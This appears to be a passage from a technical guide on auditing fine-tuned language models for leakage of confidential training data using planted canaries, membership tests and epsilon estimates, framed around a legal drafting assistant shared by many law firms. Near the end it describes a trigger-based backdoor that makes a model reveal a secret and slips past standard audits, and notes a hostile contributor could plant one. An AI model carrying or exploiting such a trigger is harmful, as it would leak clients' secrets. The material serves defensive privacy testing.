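A six-digit secret has a million possible values. Its exposure is 19.9, the maximum, if the model ranks it first, and 10.0 if the model ranks it 1,000th. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A model that has never seen a random secret is equally likely to put it at any rank, so half of the control secrets should score below about 1.

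A break fee of up to 10 per cent, stated in hundredths of a percentage point, has 1,000 possible values, so its maximum exposure is 10.0. Any model would rank a round fee such as 3.00 above 3.65, whatever it was trained on. Drawing the fees at random and subtracting the controls' typical score removes the advantage of round numbers.

Exposure detects memorisation too weak to show up in the model's answers, but it requires token probabilities for text the tester supplies, so the vendor usually has to compute it internally. A high score does not mean that firm B will see the secret. In Noor and colleagues' models trained without privacy noise, exposure ranked leaked canaries above unleaked ones only 69 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

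Reconstruction lift counts secrets that do come out:

lift = trained canaries completed − control canaries completed

If the model completes 46 of 1,000 trained canaries and 6 of 1,000 controls, the lift is 4 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary, take its most probable continuation, and count a match if the next 10 tokens are within five edits of the original. To test for leakage between customers, the vendor should also measure lift with requests that firm B's lawyers would plausibly write, since firm B may not have those 50 tokens.

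### Turning a membership test into an estimate of ε

The vendor can also run membership inference on the canaries, flagging each one whose probability has risen by more than a set amount since the base model. Suppose it flags 200 of 1,000 trained canaries and 10 of 1,000 controls, which are rates of 20 and 1 per cent. Ignoring δ, differential privacy with a given ε allows the first rate to be at most e^ε times the second. The training therefore cannot have satisfied any ε below roughly

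ln(0.20 / 0.01) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tests for leaks of secrets in prompts instead of weights, also computes the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' unflagged shares and uses the larger result. Here the second figure is ln(0.99 / 0.80), or 0.2, so the estimate stays at 3.0.

This figure is rough because both rates come from samples. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes the usual correction, which replaces the trained canaries' rate with a lower confidence limit and the controls' rate with an upper one. With 95 per cent confidence overall, the limits are about 17.6 and 1.8 per cent, and the estimate falls to 2.3. If a vendor had advertised ε = 1 for each record, this result would show that something was wrong with its training or its calculation. The result would not contradict a claim of ε = 8, but it would not confirm that claim either.

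The result applies only to the kind of data the vendor planted. Canaries that appear once test the protection of single records, and canaries with twenty copies test the protection of groups of twenty. To test a limit on leakage for whole customers, the vendor would have to invent many customers, include a random half of them in the training data, and see whether it could tell from the model which ones it had used.

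Early audits estimated ε by training hundreds or thousands of models with and without one canary. Steinke and colleagues reduced this to a single training run in 2023, as described in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The auditor creates many canaries, adds a random half of them to the training data, trains one model, and guesses which canaries were included, abstaining on the doubtful ones. Ignoring δ again, the probability that a guess is right is at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the best estimate of ε is ln 9, or 2.2, and the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is 1.6.

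Mahloujifar and colleagues later paired the canaries and had the auditor guess which one in each pair the model had trained on. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) shows that in differentially private training the canaries' scores approach a bell curve, and uses this to get more information from one run. One-run audits can give a looser limit than audits that use many runs, but they are practical for a vendor to repeat for every release.

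### How many canaries a clean result needs

If each of n independent secrets has probability p of leaking, the chance that none leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent. A vendor that finds no leaks among 300 independent canaries can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the leak rate is below about 1 per cent. If the pool contains 10,000 real secrets of the same kind, as many as 100 might still leak. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 canaries.

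Cooper and colleagues calculate that a tester also needs to sample a prompt about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage that the model produces once in a hundred attempts. Testing one canary 300 times doesn't show whether the model leaks the others.

Splitting the canaries into groups weakens the conclusion about each group. If the 300 canaries in the protocol are divided equally among four repetition levels, a clean result for the 75 with thirty copies cannot rule out a rate as high as 3.9 per cent. If a vendor spreads 1,000 canaries over forty firms, a clean result for one firm's 25 cannot rule out a rate as high as 11 per cent.

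Noor and colleagues' results for differentially private training should be read the same way. With ε = 5 for each record, no secret leaked in 9,600 trials on four models, even at fifty copies. But the trials reused the same 800 secrets, and only 80 of those had fifty copies, so the true leakage rate at fifty copies could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent for any one model. The protection also reduced Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79 to 47 per cent.

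### What surrounds a canary in training

Two tests with the same number of canaries and copies can give opposite results. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. Each of their 64 canaries linked an invented customer to a four-digit code, which has a maximum exposure of 13.3. They hid the code from the model whenever they measured exposure.

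| Copies of each canary | Training condition | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Code in the target only | 13.3 |
| 64 | Code in both input and target | Below 1.2 |
| 8 | In the first fifth of training, constant learning rate | 3.7 |
| 8 | In the last fifth of training, constant learning rate | 13.3 |
| 8 | In the first fifth of training, falling learning rate | 8.8 |
| 8 | In the last fifth of training, falling learning rate | 1.3 |
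| 4 | All canaries have four copies | 3.4 |
| 4 | Other canaries have different numbers of copies | 13.3 |

Whether the code appeared in the model's input during training had the largest effect. If it did, the model learned to copy the code and hardly stored it. When the input contained a different code after training, the model always returned the new one.

If the summary of firm A's deal states the fee but omits the cutoff day, the drafting assistant can copy the fee from the summary but has to store the day. A vendor that plants only canaries with complete summaries would conclude that its model stores very little, and would miss the day. The vendor should find out which terms in its real training data appear only in the clauses, and plant canaries of that kind. The test prompt should leave out the secret, because a model that repeats a fee from the prompt has disclosed nothing.

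The experiment also suggests an easy precaution, which is to include every confidential figure from a clause in the summary that accompanies the clause. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure in this setting as a general guarantee. The precaution would probably fail if the vendor also trained the model to predict the summaries.

The last two rows complicate the protocol, which mixes canaries with different numbers of copies. The heavily repeated canaries may make the others easier to recover, so the vendor could overestimate the risk to a secret that appears once. But real contract files also contain a mixture, so a test in which every canary appeared once could underestimate that risk. A vendor with the resources for two runs should do one of each kind. Canaries in the same run are also not fully independent because of this effect, so the confidence limits above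 are somewhat optimistic.

### Google's audit of a model tuned on email

Mitchell and colleagues published one of the most detailed audits of this kind in June 2026. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 adapter, making one pass over about 466,000 Enron emails. For each kind of canary, they made 6,000 texts, trained on a random 3,000 and kept the rest as controls. They planted 1, 3, 10 or 30 copies of each training canary. At ten copies each, the 3,000 canaries made up 6.4 per cent of the training data, more than a vendor would want in a product.

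Their main proposal is a way to write canaries. They asked the chat version of the base model for realistic internal emails from an American energy company and sampled the answers at a high temperature. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so values above 1 make unlikely words more common. At 0.8 the emails read normally, at 1.5 the wording is slightly odd, and at 3 most of the text is gibberish in several alphabets. The researchers compared these canaries with five other designs.

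| Design | How the researchers made it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 60 tokens drawn at random | Hard for a small adapter to learn |
| Held-out emails | Real emails kept out of the training data | Requires private data |
| Real opening, generated ending | 30 tokens from a real email and 30 from a model | Requires private data |
| Repeated rare pair | Two rare tokens, repeated 30 times | Resembles no real record |
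| Filled-in template | Invented name, address, job and phone number in fixed wording | Most of the wording is identical |

High-temperature canaries gave the strongest results in membership tests. In reconstruction tests, canaries sampled at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 worked best, beating every older design. It is easy to detect when a model has memorised unusual text, but the model is more likely to write out text that is already fairly plausible. A contract with one odd figure is plausible text, so moderate temperatures should suit the law firms better.

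The best temperature also depended on the adapter's rank. On the smaller Gemma 3 1B, with ten copies of each canary, the strongest membership results came at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 for rank 4, 1.5 for rank 16 and 2 for rank 64. Only full fine-tuning had enough capacity to learn random tokens thoroughly. A vendor that planted random strings in a small adapter's training data could find no leakage because the adapter had failed to learn those strings, even though it had stored secrets that looked more like ordinary text.

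In a further experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 3 1B with so little privacy noise that the formal guarantee was practically worthless. Only the high-temperature canaries revealed leakage that the researchers considered concerning, so an audit with any of the older designs would have passed the model.

The tests took little compute. Fine-tuning the large model took four hours on 32 chips, and auditing it took about ten minutes on the same number.

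### Testing synthetic text before using it

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether traces of the canaries survive in the tuned model's output. A vendor needs this test if it replaces firm A's contracts with synthetic ones before pooling. The researchers generated 100,000 emails from the tuned model, trained a second model on them, and ran the membership test on the second model. This method can detect small shifts in wording spread over thousands of emails, even when no email repeats a canary. An older method collects statistics on pairs of neighbouring tokens instead. The table gives the share of trained canaries that each method recognised while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the controls. Each trained canary appeared ten times in the original training data.

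| Canary | Second language model | Token-pair statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 17.2% | 1.2% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 32.7% | 1.5% |
| Temperature 3.0 | 24.3% | 1.5% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Held-out emails | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The older method scores close to the 1 per cent expected from guessing, which makes the synthetic emails look almost perfectly safe. With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the new method recognised less than 3 per cent of any kind. The synthetic text revealed much less than the tuned model did, since a test on the model itself perfectly separated the highest-temperature canaries from their controls. But the researchers could complete some canaries from the synthetic emails alone, so a vendor cannot assume that such text is safe to pool.

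The paper's pseudocode passes the canaries to the second round of training, although the description says that the second model trains on the synthetic emails. A vendor that copies the procedure should keep the canaries out of that round, because otherwise it would find them whether or not they had leaked.

### What a customer can test without the vendor's help

Firm A can run a smaller version of the test itself. It invents several deals, chooses at random which ones to put among the files it gives the vendor, and keeps the rest as controls. Before training begins, it can leave a sealed list of the chosen deals with a third party so that it can prove its choice later. It should also check that its contract allows it to submit invented records.

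After the next release, somebody asks the model about all the deals, preferably from an account without access to firm A's documents, because the assistant might retrieve the planted file if asked from firm A's own account. The forty firms could agree to query one another's canaries, which would directly test for leakage from one customer to another.

A tester who sees only the model's text output can still detect leakage if the secret is long. Suppose firm A plants twenty deals, each with a random six-digit reference number, and collects 100 answers about each deal, with one number per answer. The chance that any of the 2,000 answers is correct by luck is about 0.2 per cent. A correct break fee would be far weaker evidence, because a model might guess it.

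Token probabilities would let the customer detect fainter traces, but not every service provides them. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists the GPT-5 and Claude interfaces as providing none, and the GPT-4 and Gemini interfaces as providing them for the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

Finding no leaks would be weak evidence that the model doesn't leak. When Noor and colleagues planted 50 secrets once each in the training data of Gemma 2 2B, the model reproduced none of them, but it reproduced 36 per cent when each secret appeared five times and 90 per cent when each appeared ten times. Firm A should therefore include each invented number in several documents that differ enough not to be removed as duplicates.

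Planted numbers also work badly if the vendor trains on ratings, because that kind of training stores few new facts. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) designed a test for this case in *Behavioral Canaries*. The customer uploads documents that contain a rare marker and gives better ratings to answers about those documents that have an odd feature, such as a short run of emoji. If the vendor trains on the documents and ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the emoji when a new document contains the marker.

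The researchers simulated 100 vendors, half of which broke a promise not to train on documents. When canaries made up 1 per cent of the training data, the test identified 67 per cent of the vendors that broke the promise in one task, though this figure is uncertain (range 33 to 77 per cent). It wrongly flagged 10 per cent of those that kept it. Getting canaries to 1 per cent of the training data would take hundreds of rated conversations, or more than a thousand for a larger training set. The method as tested also needs token probabilities. With a 10 per cent false-positive rate, a positive result might justify asking for an inspection, but not a claim for breach of contract.

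### Old documents and the model's own account

If a customer planted nothing in advance, a membership test on its existing files can mislead when the comparison files come from a different period. Suppose firm A gave the vendor its contracts from 2024 and compares them with contracts from 2026, which the vendor never had. The older contracts may be more predictable to the model because its initial training covered the laws, companies and interest rates of that time. The test would then appear to detect training on firm A's files even if the vendor had never trained on them.

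Comparing the tuned model with its base model removes some of this bias but not all, because the tuned model could have learned the same things from other firms' 2024 contracts. Testers can check whether a program can tell the two groups of contracts apart without using the vendor's model. If it can, the groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. Only choosing at random, before training, which texts to include, as with canaries, fully avoids the problem.

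Asking the model whether it has seen firm A's contracts proves nothing. A language model has no list of its training documents to check, so it generates a probable answer, as it does for any question. It might say yes because the question suggests it, or no because its developer trained it to deny such things. Huang and colleagues also got no useful answers when they asked tuned models directly about the patients in the models' training data. If the answer includes a secret that only firm A knew, however, the secret is evidence that the vendor can test against controls.

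### What a pass leaves open

Mitchell and colleagues regard a clean audit as necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private. The result covers only secrets that resemble the canaries. If the canaries are invented break fees, the audit gives little evidence about whether the model would leak a client's lowest price from an email, or a term that recurs in more documents than any canary did.

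A vendor's leakage test covers only the attacks the vendor tried. In tests by Ilić and colleagues on the same kinds of fine-tuned model, a simple test based on loss ranked a training text above an unseen one 62 per cent of the time, while their learned detector did so 91 per cent of the time. A vendor with only the simple test could easily have judged the leakage slight.

Even a good membership test can miss a disclosure. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built a model that writes out a secret word for word when a prompt contains a particular trigger, and standard audits based on loss did not detect this. Firm B might be able to create a similar trigger by planting data, so a vendor should include a hostile contributor in at least one test run. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a limit on how well anyone can recognise training records does not limit how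 easily a model produces them. Some of their examples matter less here because they involve text that the base model was already likely to write.

A passing result holds only until the weights change, because later training on unrelated facts or on a customer's own records can make old secrets easier to recover. More thorough sampling would catch some of these cases in advance. In a supplementary experiment by Li and colleagues, the answers GPT-2 Large generated for the attack already included about 50 of the correct addresses.

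Finally, searching for planted figures will miss facts that the model reveals without quoting them. The vendor could extend the protocol by inventing a merger, scattering hints of it across a dozen of firm A's documents without naming it, and asking from firm B's account which companies might combine. As controls, it would need similar invented mergers that it did not plant. Judging whether a vague answer reveals the merger is harder than matching a number, so the people who judge the answers should not know which mergers the vendor planted.
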